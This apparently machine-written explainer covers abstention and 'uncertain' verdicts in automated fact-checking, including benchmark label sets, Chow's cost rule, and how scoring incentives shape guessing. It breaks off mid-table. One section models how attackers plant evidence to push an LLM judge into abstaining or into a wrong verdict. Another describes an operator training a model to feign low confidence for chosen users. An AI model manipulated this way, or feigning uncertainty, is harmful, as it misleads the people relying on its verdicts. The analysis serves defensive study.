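# Forced true-or-false verdicts and the "uncertain" option in automated fact-checking

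## What a fact-checking system can answer, and what "uncertain" means

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true, based on evidence that the software retrieves or a person supplies. It is intended for journalists, content moderators and scientists, who encounter more claims than they can check by hand. The system reads a short statement and returns a verdict from a fixed list, called its verdict set. Some verdict sets contain only "true" and "false" (or "supported" and "refuted"), so every verdict is a forced choice. Others add an option such as "uncertain", "unverifiable" or "not enough information". This option can prevent a confident mistake, but a system may also choose it when the evidence is enough to reach a correct true-or-false verdict.

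### One claim through the pipeline

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: spotting claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification. Liu and colleagues note that most systems choose between two or three verdicts. The uncertain answer comes out of the retrieval and prediction stages, which *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes. Given a claim *c* and a document collection *D*, the system picks the *K* documents most relevant to *c*, then predicts a verdict *y* from *c* and those documents. The model that predicts *y* is the judge, now often a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. The fixed set of passages it receives is the evidence packet. A poor packet makes verdicts much less accurate.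 When Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved passages with ones that annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", a search of Wikipedia would return the opening of her article, which describes her as a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer and record producer. The judge then has to reach a verdict from a passage that is on topic but doesn't mention Canada.

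If the only options are true and false, a sensible judge will answer false and be right. If there is a third option, the answer depends on the instructions. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used this same claim to explain when annotators should choose "not enough information" (NEI). Annotators were told not to use their own knowledge of the world, and because people can hold two citizenships, the sentence about a Colombian singer does not rule out her also being a Canadian citizen. A "refuted" label would require more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

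Five years later Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, put the same claim into their own guidelines and allowed the opposite answer. So much has been written about Shakira, they reasoned, that any tie to Canada would have left a trace. Finding none, an annotator may call the claim refuted. (Andreas Vlachos is an author of both papers.)

The AVeriTeC and FEVER guidelines differ in how they treat a search that finds nothing. AVeriTeC also has four labels to FEVER's three, but the extra label doesn't matter here. Finding nothing counts against a claim to the extent that it is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If Shakira were Canadian, a search would almost certainly find evidence of it. Another example from the AVeriTeC guidelines is the claim that the Covid-19 curfew was Kenya's first nationwide curfew since independence. A search finds no earlier curfew,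 but records of one might never have reached the internet. Finding nothing would therefore be fairly likely whether the claim is true or false, and the guidelines call for "not enough evidence".

AVeriTeC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", applies when the packet holds evidence on both sides. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran their system on the claim that the drug pair lopinavir/ritonavir had shown favourable clinical responses against coronavirus. The system returned one abstract reporting that viral loads fell after treatment and another reporting that the drugs had failed to cure infected patients. A forced choice makes the judge take a side. A three-way set adds only NEI, which describes this packet poorly because it contains plenty of information.

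| Claim and what the search finds | True or false only | FEVER's three labels | AVeriTeC's four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakira is Canadian; sources call her Colombian | False | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide one; no earlier one turns up | A guess | Not enough information | Not enough evidence |
| Lopinavir/ritonavir worked against coronavirus; one abstract for, one against | Whichever abstract the judge finds stronger | Not enough information, for want of a better label | Conflicting evidence |

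FEVER contains neither the Kenyan claim nor the drug claim, so its entries for those two are extrapolations from the guidelines.

A system can also assemble the four-way verdict with a simple rule. The baseline that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built first labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant. If both supporting and refuting pieces are present, the verdict is "conflicting". If only one kind is present, the verdict is "supported" or "refuted" accordingly, and if neither is present, it is "not enough evidence". Even when the baseline worked from the annotators' own evidence, only about 10% of its "conflicting" verdicts were correct, because the component that labels each piece often labeled added context as refuting.

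### Where the label sets come from

Most later work uses one of four benchmarks, which are collections of claims with reference labels used to score systems. The three-way label set dates from FEVER in 2018. Its annotators rewrote Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 claims and labelled each one supported, refuted or not enough information (NEI), the last for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle. FEVER 2.0 followed in 2019 with the same labels and a harder test, for which competing teams wrote claims designed to cause errors. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report that every system scored lower on these adversarial claims. The system with the highest ordinary score fell from 68.46% to 35.82%.

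Wadden and colleagues built the SciFact dataset (2020), which applies the three labels to scientific claims. It contains 1,409 claims and a corpus of 5,183 research abstracts, and each label is given to a claim paired with an abstract. The researchers argued that an overall verdict on a scientific claim would require a systematic review by experts.

AVeriTeC (2023) moved to real claims, taking 4,568 from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations, and added the label for conflicting evidence. ClimateFEVER, a 2020 dataset of climate claims, already had the same four labels, according to Usmanova and colleagues.

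The share of claims labelled uncertain differs between these collections, which affects how much a system can gain by using the uncertain answer. A third of FEVER's test claims are NEI, so a system that never abstained could get at most two thirds of the labels right. In AVeriTeC's test set, the two uncertain labels together cover 12.5% of claims, so the same system could reach at most 87.5%. Actual systems do poorly on these uncertain claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no entrant in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either the not-enough-evidence or the conflicting-evidence class.

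### Five things one label can mean

In *Scientific Fact-Checking*, a survey of the field's datasets, Vladika and Matthes (2023) found that the label NEI can mean different things in different datasets. In SciFact, it means that none of the candidate abstracts contains suitable evidence. In other datasets, it means that relevant evidence exists but states or implies that nobody yet knows enough to decide. A reader who sees only "NEI" cannot tell whether suitable evidence was missing or the scientific question is still open. Counting these two, a single uncertain label can stand for at least five situations.

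The simplest case of uncertainty is that the search found no evidence, perhaps because nobody has written about the matter or because the query was bad. System builders have adopted opposite rules for this case. *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and checks it, instructs the judge to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't address the claim. According to the paper, a naive judge without that rule mistakes missing evidence for contradiction and overcounts false claims. By contrast, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a lack of support after a search as a refutation. On 406 molecular biology claims, its judge read five retrieved abstracts and agreed with the expert labels only 52.2% of the time. It returned "refute" too often, marking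 true claims false when the search was weak.

Sometimes a search finds relevant evidence, but not enough to settle the claim. One AVeriTeC claim held that India's government had announced an internet shutdown to avoid panic about the coronavirus. A search finds that Indian law permits such a shutdown, but finds no announcement. If the government's usual channels had published in English, the missing announcement would have counted against the claim. They did not, so the guidelines call for "not enough evidence". In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) insist on distinguishing this case from an empty search, a distinction that the construction of NEI examples often blurs. They also treat NEI as a property of the pair (*c*, *E*), the claim together with its evidence set, rather than of the claim alone, so the right label may change if the evidence changes.

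Conflict between sources, as with the coronavirus drugs, is a third situation, and datasets don't label it consistently. AVeriTeC's label for it also covers claims that are accurate but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed, even though her record isn't in doubt. PUBHEALTH, a dataset of health claims in the survey by Vladika and Matthes, has a "mixed" label for statements with one true part and one false part, which differs from both conflicting sources and misleading claims.

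Sometimes the evidence shows that the answer is unknown, as when a medical review concludes that there are too few trials to judge a treatment. More searching will not help, and the judge can be entirely confident in its reading of the evidence. "Uncertain" is then the complete answer, and neither "true" nor "false" would be correct.

In the last situation, the uncertainty comes from the model. The packet may contain enough evidence to settle the claim, but the judge fails to interpret it with confidence and abstains. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites a study by Joren and colleagues in which small language models abstained or erred even when they had sufficient material, while large ones tended to answer even when the material was insufficient. An uncertain verdict from a small model may therefore indicate little about the evidence, and a decisive verdict (true or false, supported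 or refuted) from a large one does not prove that the evidence was adequate.

### Abstention, refusal and failure

In all five situations the system abstains, meaning that it tries to check the claim and returns an "uncertain" verdict. In a refusal, the model declines the task, for instance because its training steers it away from the topic, and returns no verdict. A technical failure, such as a page that does not load, a request that times out, or unreadable output, does not count as a verdict either.

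Annotators can easily tell a technical failure from a lack of evidence. When a fact-checking article gave an error message or would not load within a minute, AVeriTeC's annotators pressed a "report and skip" button, which removed the claim without labelling it. Software has to record the difference explicitly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* distinguishes cases where the judge abstains from cases where the judge decides but a validation rule overrides its answer. Both produce the output "insufficient evidence". Logging timeouts under that label too would make a broken system look cautious.

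### Errors prevented, answers lost

The central question about the "uncertain" option is when it prevents errors and when it replaces correct answers. Over-commitment is answering true or false when a claim's reference label is uncertain, and over-abstention is answering "uncertain" when the reference label is true or false.

In a small test by Ai and colleagues, two language models differed widely in how often they answered "uncertain". The test used 85 claims about nuclear physics and provided no retrieved evidence. The team had already removed claims that a language model could answer from memory, so low accuracy was to be expected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 95% of the claims and agreed with the reference label on 5%, so it made almost no errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 7%. It got 31% right, about six times as many as Claude, but by subtraction it got about 62% wrong.

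Whether Claude's abstentions were mistakes depends on the standard used. Every reference label in that dataset is decisive, so each abstention counts as over-abstention against those labels. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) holds that no objective ground truth exists for when a model should abstain, and uses a practical test instead. Under this test, the model should decide if the search returned the matching article and answer NEI otherwise. Claude worked without search, so all of its abstentions were correct by that test.

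## What an uncertain verdict costs in theory, and why an attacker may aim for it

Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the nuclear physics test by Ai and colleagues depends on how harmful an abstention is compared with a wrong verdict. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a correct verdict 0 and an abstention *c* (which from here on stands for this penalty, not a claim). Claude's average penalty per claim is then 0.95*c*, all from abstentions, and Gemini's is 0.62 + 0.07*c* from errors and abstentions together. The two are equal when *c* is about 0.70, so Claude did better on these claims if an abstention does less than about 70% of the harm of a wrong verdict, and Gemini did better if it does more.

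### When deciding is worth the risk

The same three costs settle what a system should do with a single claim. Chow worked out the rule in 1957, and Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, restates it for modern machine learning. Suppose the judge gives the likelier of the two verdicts a probability of *p*. If the judge returns that verdict, it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of deciding is 1 − *p*. Abstaining costs *c* whatever the truth turns out to be. Deciding is at least as cheap when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, which rearranges to:

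*p* ≥ 1 − *c*

If a human fact-checker needs one hour to review a claim that the system marks uncertain and ten hours to repair the damage from a published error, then *c* is 0.1, and the system should choose true or false only when that verdict has a probability of at least 0.90. The likelier of the two verdicts always has a probability of at least 0.5, so once *c* reaches 0.5, the system should never answer "uncertain".

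Rabanser writes that the threshold depends on the cost of abstaining and on how common each class is. With the costs above, class frequency needs no separate term, because the probability *p* is the judge's estimate given the evidence and should already reflect how often claims of this kind are false.

A platform that removes posts may consider it worse to call a true claim false than to let a false one through. If the penalty is *a* for wrongly answering "true", *b* for wrongly answering "false" and *c* for answering "uncertain", the same reasoning gives two thresholds. The platform should answer "true" when the probability that the claim is true is at least 1 − *c*/*a*, and "false" when the probability that it is false is at least 1 − *c*/*b*. With *c* at 0.1, *a* at 1 and *b* at 2, the thresholds are 0.90 for "true" and 0.95 for "false".

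Chow's rule also assumes that every claim is either true or false. In a dataset like FEVER, "not enough information" can itself be the correct label, and abstaining then costs nothing. Let *n* be the probability that the reference label is uncertain. Abstaining now has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *n*), and deciding still costs 1 − *p*, since a decisive verdict on such a claim counts as an error. The threshold becomes:

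*p* ≥ 1 − *c* + *cn*

With *c* at 0.4 and *n* at 0.2, it rises from 0.60 to 0.68. When abstaining carries a small penalty, the correction hardly matters. With *c* at 0.1 and the same *n*, the value rises from 0.90 to 0.92.

All of this depends on *p* being accurate. If a judge reports 0.95 on a set of claims but is right on only 80% of them, each decision has an expected loss of 0.20. That is twice the penalty for abstaining at *c* = 0.1, but under the rule the system still decides. Rabanser notes that the standard confidence score, the highest probability in a model's output, tends to be too high on ambiguous inputs. Developers can use held-out examples to correct it, for instance with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities.

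Many fact-checkers built on language models apply no threshold. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) searches the web and scholarly databases, runs code where a claim can be computed, and then lets the language model choose "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". No formula turns the confidence score into an abstention. Such a system still behaves as if abstaining carried some penalty, but nobody has chosen that penalty, and it may differ from one topic or phrasing to the next.

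### Measuring the trade-off

Four measures describe how a system uses the uncertain option:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims that receive a decisive verdict.
- **Selective accuracy** is the share of those decisive verdicts that are correct. Its complement, the share that are wrong, is the selective risk.
- **The over-abstention rate** is the number of over-abstentions divided by the number of claims with a decisive reference label.
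- **The over-commitment rate** is the number of over-commitments divided by the number of claims with an uncertain reference label.

Suppose a judge reads ten claims, and its confidence in the likelier verdict, true or false, is 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55. The reference label is "uncertain" for the claims at 0.78 and 0.55 and decisive for the other eight. Of those eight, the judge's likelier verdict is wrong for the claims at 0.91 and 0.62 and correct for the rest.

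| Decide at or above | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Over-abstention | Over-commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 40% | 100% (4 of 4) | 50% (4 of 8) | 0% (0 of 2) |
| 0.90 | 50% | 80% (4 of 5) | 38% (3 of 8) | 0% (0 of 2) |
| 0.75 | 70% | 71% (5 of 7) | 25% (2 of 8) | 50% (1 of 2) |
| 0.50 (forced choice) | 100% | 60% (6 of 10) | 0% (0 of 8) | 100% (2 of 2) |

An over-abstention can lose a correct answer or prevent an error, so counting over-abstentions can overstate the number of correct answers lost. At a threshold of 0.90, the judge over-abstains on the claims at 0.84, 0.70 and 0.62. It would have answered the first two correctly and the third incorrectly, so abstaining lost two correct answers and prevented one error. Telling these cases apart requires a second run in which the same judge has to decide.

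Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. For this judge, risk stays at 0% up to 40% coverage and ends at 40% when the judge answers every claim. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. Averaging the risk over the ten coverage levels, from one claim answered to all ten, gives an area of about 0.16. If the judge's four wrong answers had been its four least confident, the area would have been 0.11.

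That difference comes from ranking, since the judge gave a wrong verdict a confidence of 0.91, higher than it gave several correct ones. Rabanser shows that corrections such as temperature scaling cannot remove this kind of error, because they change the confidence values but not their order. They help an operator find the point on the curve that matches a given *c*. The curve itself improves only if the judge gets better at identifying the claims it is likely to get wrong.

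Yang applied these measures to 95 claims, all with a true-or-false reference label, and compared the system with a forced-choice baseline that used the same language model (GPT-5.4) and ordinary web search. The system abstained on six claims, a coverage of 93.7%, and had a selective accuracy of 97.8%. The baseline answered every claim and got 97.9% right. Each therefore made two errors, but the system gave 87 correct verdicts and the baseline gave 93. In Chow's terms, the total costs were 2 + 6*c* for the system and 2 for the baseline, so the baseline did better at any positive *c*.

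Yang interprets the abstentions as caution about weak evidence, because the system had tagged five of the six as resting on web pages, news or forums. But it had tagged most of the other claims the same way, so the tags do little to support this interpretation. The claims were also easy for this model, which got 96.8% right without any tools, and the baseline was a different system, not the same one without the option to abstain. A system that never abstained also achieved 97.8%, so the result is best read as a warning against assuming that high selective accuracy comes from abstaining.

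To calculate the area under the curve, Yang ranks all 95 predictions by confidence, including the six uncertain ones. The paper defines an uncertain verdict as incorrect. If the area follows that definition, abstentions count as errors, even though the curve is meant to show what a system gains by abstaining. Areas from two papers are comparable only if both treat uncertain verdicts the same way.

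*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on auditing 750 cases built from real hospital records, with questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems could answer yes or no, or give one of two uncertain verdicts, one for missing data and one for cases that remain medically ambiguous after a full review. All 16 systems had a higher over-commitment rate than over-abstention rate. The two rates have different denominators, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean a larger number of errors. The reference verdicts came from a group of language models calibrated against clinicians on a subset of cases, so they are less certain than labels written by experts for each case.

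Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little. The rates support this, but in a collection where few claims are uncertain, a system could still make more unnecessary abstentions than unwarranted verdicts. In AVeriTeC's test set, 12.5% of claims are uncertain. Among 1,000 claims with the same label shares, an over-commitment rate of 60% would produce 75 unwarranted verdicts, while an over-abstention rate of 10% would produce about 88 unnecessary abstentions.

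### How scoring changes behaviour

If systems tend to decide too often, the way developers score them may be one cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess because most tests reward guessing. They consider graders that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because any answer with a chance of being right has an expected score above zero and an abstention always scores zero.

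The incentive to guess is strong for a true-or-false claim, because even a coin toss scores half a point on average. Suppose two fact-checkers each know the answer to 80 claims out of 100 and have no idea about the other 20. One abstains on those 20 and scores 80. The other guesses and can expect to score 90, with ten false verdicts. Anyone choosing by accuracy will pick the guesser. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

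Their survey of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and an abstention can earn partial credit. These are general tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Fact-checking benchmarks with an uncertain label differ somewhat, because "uncertain" is the correct answer for some of their claims.

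Under plain accuracy on such a benchmark, an abstention on a claim with a decisive label scores as badly as an error, so *c* is 1 and the threshold in the formula with *n*, 1 − *c* + *cn*, reduces to *n*. The best strategy is then to return the most likely label. A judge that gives "refuted" 45%, "not enough information" 40% and "supported" 15% should answer "refuted", even though this will probably be wrong. Where uncertain labels are rare, as in AVeriTeC, a judge with little evidence will seldom rate the uncertain label most likely. This may partly explain why entrants in the AVeriTeC competition did so badly on the uncertain classes.

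The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Answering has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the test-setter charges *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9 points, and one of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

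This is Chow's rule in different units. A correct answer scores 1 point more than an abstention and 1 + *k* points more than a wrong answer, so *c* equals 1/(1 + *k*).

| Scoring scheme | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain | Decide when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, two labels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (always) |
| Penalty of 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 0.90 |
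| SV-COMP, answer "true" | 2 | −32 | 0 | 0.94 |
| SV-COMP, answer "false" | 1 | −16 | 0 | 0.94 |

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer discourages guessing on open questions, where the best guess may have a 10% chance of being right. It doesn't discourage a true-or-false judge from guessing, because the likelier of the two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

Stating the penalty also makes comparisons fairer. If the instructions leave it out, a cautious system and a bold one are each optimal for some penalty, so their ranking depends on a number the developers had to guess. If the instructions state a confidence threshold, a good system should adjust to it. Testers can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether the system's errors fall as the required confidence rises.

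The last two rows of the table come from SV-COMP, an annual competition for tools that check whether a computer program has a required property, such as never overflowing an integer. The tools answer "true", "false" or "unknown". *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists the scores, which have not changed since 2021. The expected score for "true" is 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 32/34, and for "false" it is *p* − 16(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 16/17. Both thresholds equal about 0.94, which corresponds to a *c* of about 0.06. They are the same because a wrong "true" loses twice as many points as a wrong "false", and a right "true" gains twice as many as a right "false".

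In practice, the confidence needed to break even is slightly higher. For most kinds of task, a tool must support its answer with a "witness", a machine-readable account of why the program is correct or how it fails, and another tool must confirm it. A correct answer earns no points if its required witness isn't confirmed. If a correct answer's witness has a 90% chance of confirmation, the break-even confidence rises from 0.941 to 0.947.

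Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *15th Competition on Software Verification* that the overall winner among tools for the C language, UAutomizer, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks, fewer than half, and gave only ten wrong answers. In the category for programs that run several processes at once, the tool iekke solved 2,473 tasks and Dartagnan solved 2,052. Dartagnan still finished ahead because it gave four wrong answers, while iekke gave 66. Ranking the two by plain accuracy would have put iekke first.

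SV-COMP is only a partial model for fact-checking. A verification tool's wrong answers come mostly from bugs or simplifications in its reasoning, which its developers can fix during the competition's training phase, when they see their results on the tasks. A fact-checker's mistakes come from ambiguous language and incomplete evidence, and debugging cannot remove them all. "Unknown" is also broader than an uncertain verdict. According to SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, it covers crashes, time-outs and running out of memory as well as problems that the tool cannot decide. Grouping these outcomes is harmless in a competition where they all score zero, but a fact-checking service needs to distinguish them.

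Developers can build the same scoring into training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. After training with this reward, the language model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions on which it had rarely abstained before. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. That works out to wrong answers on about 27% of all the questions, compared with somewhat under 78% before training. The model also answered slightly fewer questions correctly overall.

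With that reward, the model could have abstained on every question and received full marks if it had learned from nothing else and had optimized perfectly. It did not, so other parts of the training or incomplete optimization must have prevented this. An intermediate reward for abstention avoids relying on either. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and that moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Both experiments used question answering rather than fact-checking, but they support the point that how often a model abstains depends on the reward developers set for it.

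### The attacker's arithmetic

So far the evidence has been incomplete but not deliberately misleading. An attacker can plant misleading pages for the search to find, or reword a claim so that the judge misreads it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the uncertain option changes what such an attacker has to achieve.

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so they are 0 when *p* is 0.5 and positive when *p* is higher. This scale is the easiest to work in because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up on it. A passage that is three times as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false raises the log-odds by ln 3, or about 1.10, whatever the judge believed before.

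Suppose a claim is false, and the judge assigns "false" a probability of 0.95 (log-odds of 2.94) on evidence that hasn't been tampered with. A three-way system returns a verdict of true or false only if that verdict's probability is at least 0.90 (log-odds of 2.20). A forced-choice system with the same judge returns the likelier verdict, so its answer changes at log-odds of 0. The attacker pushes the log-odds down towards "true".

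| Size of the shift | Forced choice | Three-way system | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.75 | False (correct) | False (correct) | Neither |
| 0.75 to 2.94 | False (correct) | Uncertain | Forced choice |
| 2.94 to 5.14 | True (wrong) | Uncertain | Three-way |
| More than 5.14 | True (wrong) | True (wrong) | Neither |

A shift of 0.75 lowers the judge's probability for "false" from 0.95 to 0.90, and the three-way system then returns "uncertain". The forced choice flips to "true" at a shift of 2.94. To get "true" from the three-way system, the attacker has to raise the judge's probability for "true" to 0.90, which takes a shift of 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14.

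An attacker needs much less evidence to cause an abstention than to cause a wrong verdict. To cause an abstention, the planted material has to look about 2.1 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio has to be 19 to flip the forced choice and 171 to make the three-way system give the wrong verdict. If the attacker can plant only passages to which the judge assigns a ratio of 1.5, and the judge treats each as independent, it takes two passages to cause an abstention, eight to flip the forced choice and 13 to make the three-way system wrong.

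Whether the uncertain option helps therefore depends on how strong attacks usually are. The systems differ in two ranges of attack strength, each 2.20 wide. Between 0.75 and 2.94, the three-way system loses *c* because it abstains where the forced choice would have been right. Between 2.94 and 5.14, it saves 1 − *c* because it abstains where the forced choice would have been wrong. With *c* at 0.1, the option lowers the average loss as long as attacks in the weaker range are less than nine times as common as those in the stronger one. This is a good case for allowing abstention, provided that an abstention really is only a tenth as bad as an error.

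An attacker may not need a wrong verdict, however. Suppose a platform puts a warning only on posts its fact-checker calls false. Someone who spreads a false claim there wants to avoid the warning, and "uncertain" achieves that as well as "true" does. This takes a shift of 0.75 against the three-way system and 2.94 against the forced choice. Judged only by whether the warning appears, the three-way system is therefore worse for shifts from 0.75 to 2.94 and no different otherwise. If the platform also displays positive verdicts, the three-way system keeps one advantage above 2.94, since the forced choice would then label a false claim as true.

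The same calculation applies in reverse to someone who wants to cast doubt on a true claim. For example, a company that wants readers to doubt an accurate news report about it may need only an uncertain verdict.

Other attackers may care about volume. If every uncertain verdict goes to a human reviewer, an attacker can fill the queue with claims that are easy to push below the threshold. At *c* = 0.1, ten induced abstentions do as much damage as one error. Chow's rule treats *c* as fixed, but when reviewers fall behind, each further abstention also delays the claims already waiting. The damage then grows faster than the number of abstentions, and the rule should be applied with a higher *c*, which means a lower threshold.

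Raising the threshold makes a wrong verdict harder to force and an abstention easier to force by the same amount. For a claim with honest log-odds of *L* and a threshold of *T* on the same scale, an attacker needs a shift of *L* + *T* to force a wrong three-way verdict and *L* − *T* to force an abstention. SV-COMP's scoring would put the threshold at 2.77. The attacker would then need a shift of 5.72 to obtain a wrong verdict, but only 0.17 to obtain an abstention, which is evidence about 1.2 times as likely under "true" as under "false".

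When the honest evidence leaves a claim open, however, and the judge starts at 0.5, the forced choice has no margin, and the slightest shift decides the verdict. The three-way system correctly answers "uncertain" until the shift reaches 2.20. Forcing a verdict on every claim would therefore make it harder for an attacker to hide a claim that the evidence settles, but it would greatly help one who wants an unsettled rumour certified as true.

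The example simplifies in two important ways. Language models do not add up evidence as neatly as the log-odds calculation does. One passage in an authoritative style might move a judge further than ten others, and a repeated passage might add nothing. The example also assumes that the judge assigns the same probabilities under both verdict sets. Removing "uncertain" from a prompt could itself change how a model interprets the evidence, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

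The attacker can also be the service's own operator. Rabanser studied a dishonest operator who trains a model to report low confidence for chosen groups of users or kinds of input, then denies them service on the grounds that the model is unsure. Overall accuracy stays high, so the usual statistics do not reveal the manipulation. A fact-checking service could be made to abstain on claims about one politician, and if those claims were 1% of the total, coverage would fall by at most one percentage point. Rabanser proposes checking calibration on a set of reference examples, where a model that reports artificially low confidence is right far more often than its confidence scores imply. The operator would also have to prove cryptographically that the audited model is the one in use.

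### What a classifier that may reject can guarantee

There is also a serious theoretical argument on the other side, that allowing a system to abstain is what makes it possible to protect it against attackers. Most guarantees for selective systems do not cover attacks. Rabanser describes a family of results in which a system with enough training examples can, with high probability, keep both its selective risk and its abstention rate below set limits. Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. For a fact-checker, a set containing both "true" and "false" amounts to an abstention. These results assume that new cases come from the same random process as the cases used to build the system. An attacker who writes claims or plants evidence breaks that assumption.

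In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) study a learner that receives correctly labelled training examples from some natural distribution, then a batch of unlabelled test inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the method may have replaced any number of the test inputs with anything. Earlier work on such attacks mostly assumed that the attacker could make only small changes to natural inputs.

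The method trains a classifier on the labelled examples, then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on those examples but disagrees on many test inputs. The training data give no reason to trust either classifier where the two disagree, so the method rejects those inputs. It repeats the search until it can find no such classifier.

This limits errors because the true labelling rule fits the training examples perfectly and is therefore a potential rival. If the classifier were wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would have continued. The method also rejects few natural inputs, since two classifiers that agree on a large natural training set will usually agree on further inputs from the same source.

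In its main form, the proof assumes that one fixed rule determines all the correct labels, including those of the attacker's inputs, and that this rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible combination. With a VC dimension of *d* and *m* examples, the limits on error and rejection are roughly proportional to the square root of *d*/*m*, so they are small only when *m* is much larger than *d*. A language model with billions of adjustable parameters is far too flexible for these limits to be informative with realistic amounts of labelled data. The method also needs to see a batch of test inputs before it answers, whereas many fact-checkers answer one claim at a time.

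The theorem limits the share of all test inputs that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, which differs from selective risk, the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. If an attacker supplies 950 of 1,000 inputs and the method rejects all of these but accepts the other 50, an error limit of 2% still allows 20 mistakes among those 50, a selective accuracy of 60%. The limit on rejections covers only natural inputs that the attacker has left unchanged, so the guarantee still holds if the method rejects every input that the attacker has touched.

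A fact-checker's input is the claim together with its evidence packet. An attacker who plants a passage in the packet of an ordinary claim changes the input, so the theorem no longer guarantees an answer to that claim. If the correct label depends on both the claim and the evidence, as Qiu and colleagues hold, "not enough information" may even be the right label for the altered packet, even though the claim is still false. This kind of guarantee protects a publisher that mainly fears printing a wrong verdict, but not a platform that warns users only about claims judged false, because withholding a verdict to keep the error rate low also leaves the post without a warning.

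## Experiments that add or remove the uncertain option

Researchers can tell whether an abstention prevented an error or lost a correct verdict only by making the same model decide the same item. Ling, Liu and colleagues ran such a test on logic problems in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026).

### Taking "Unknown" off the list

Each problem gives some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true or false. This resembles judging a claim from an evidence packet, except that the evidence always proves or disproves the claim. Half of the 1,000 problems came from FLD, a collection of computer-generated proofs of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, whose premises are in ordinary language. Each half had 250 true conclusions and 250 false ones. Three commercial models answered every problem twice,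 first with only "True" and "False" as options, then with "Unknown" added.

| Model and problem set | Forced: correct | Forced: wrong | With "Unknown": correct | With "Unknown": wrong | Abstained | Break-even *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 21.6% | 53.0% | 4.6% | 42.4% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 38.1% | 23.2% | 7.4% | 69.4% | 0.44 |
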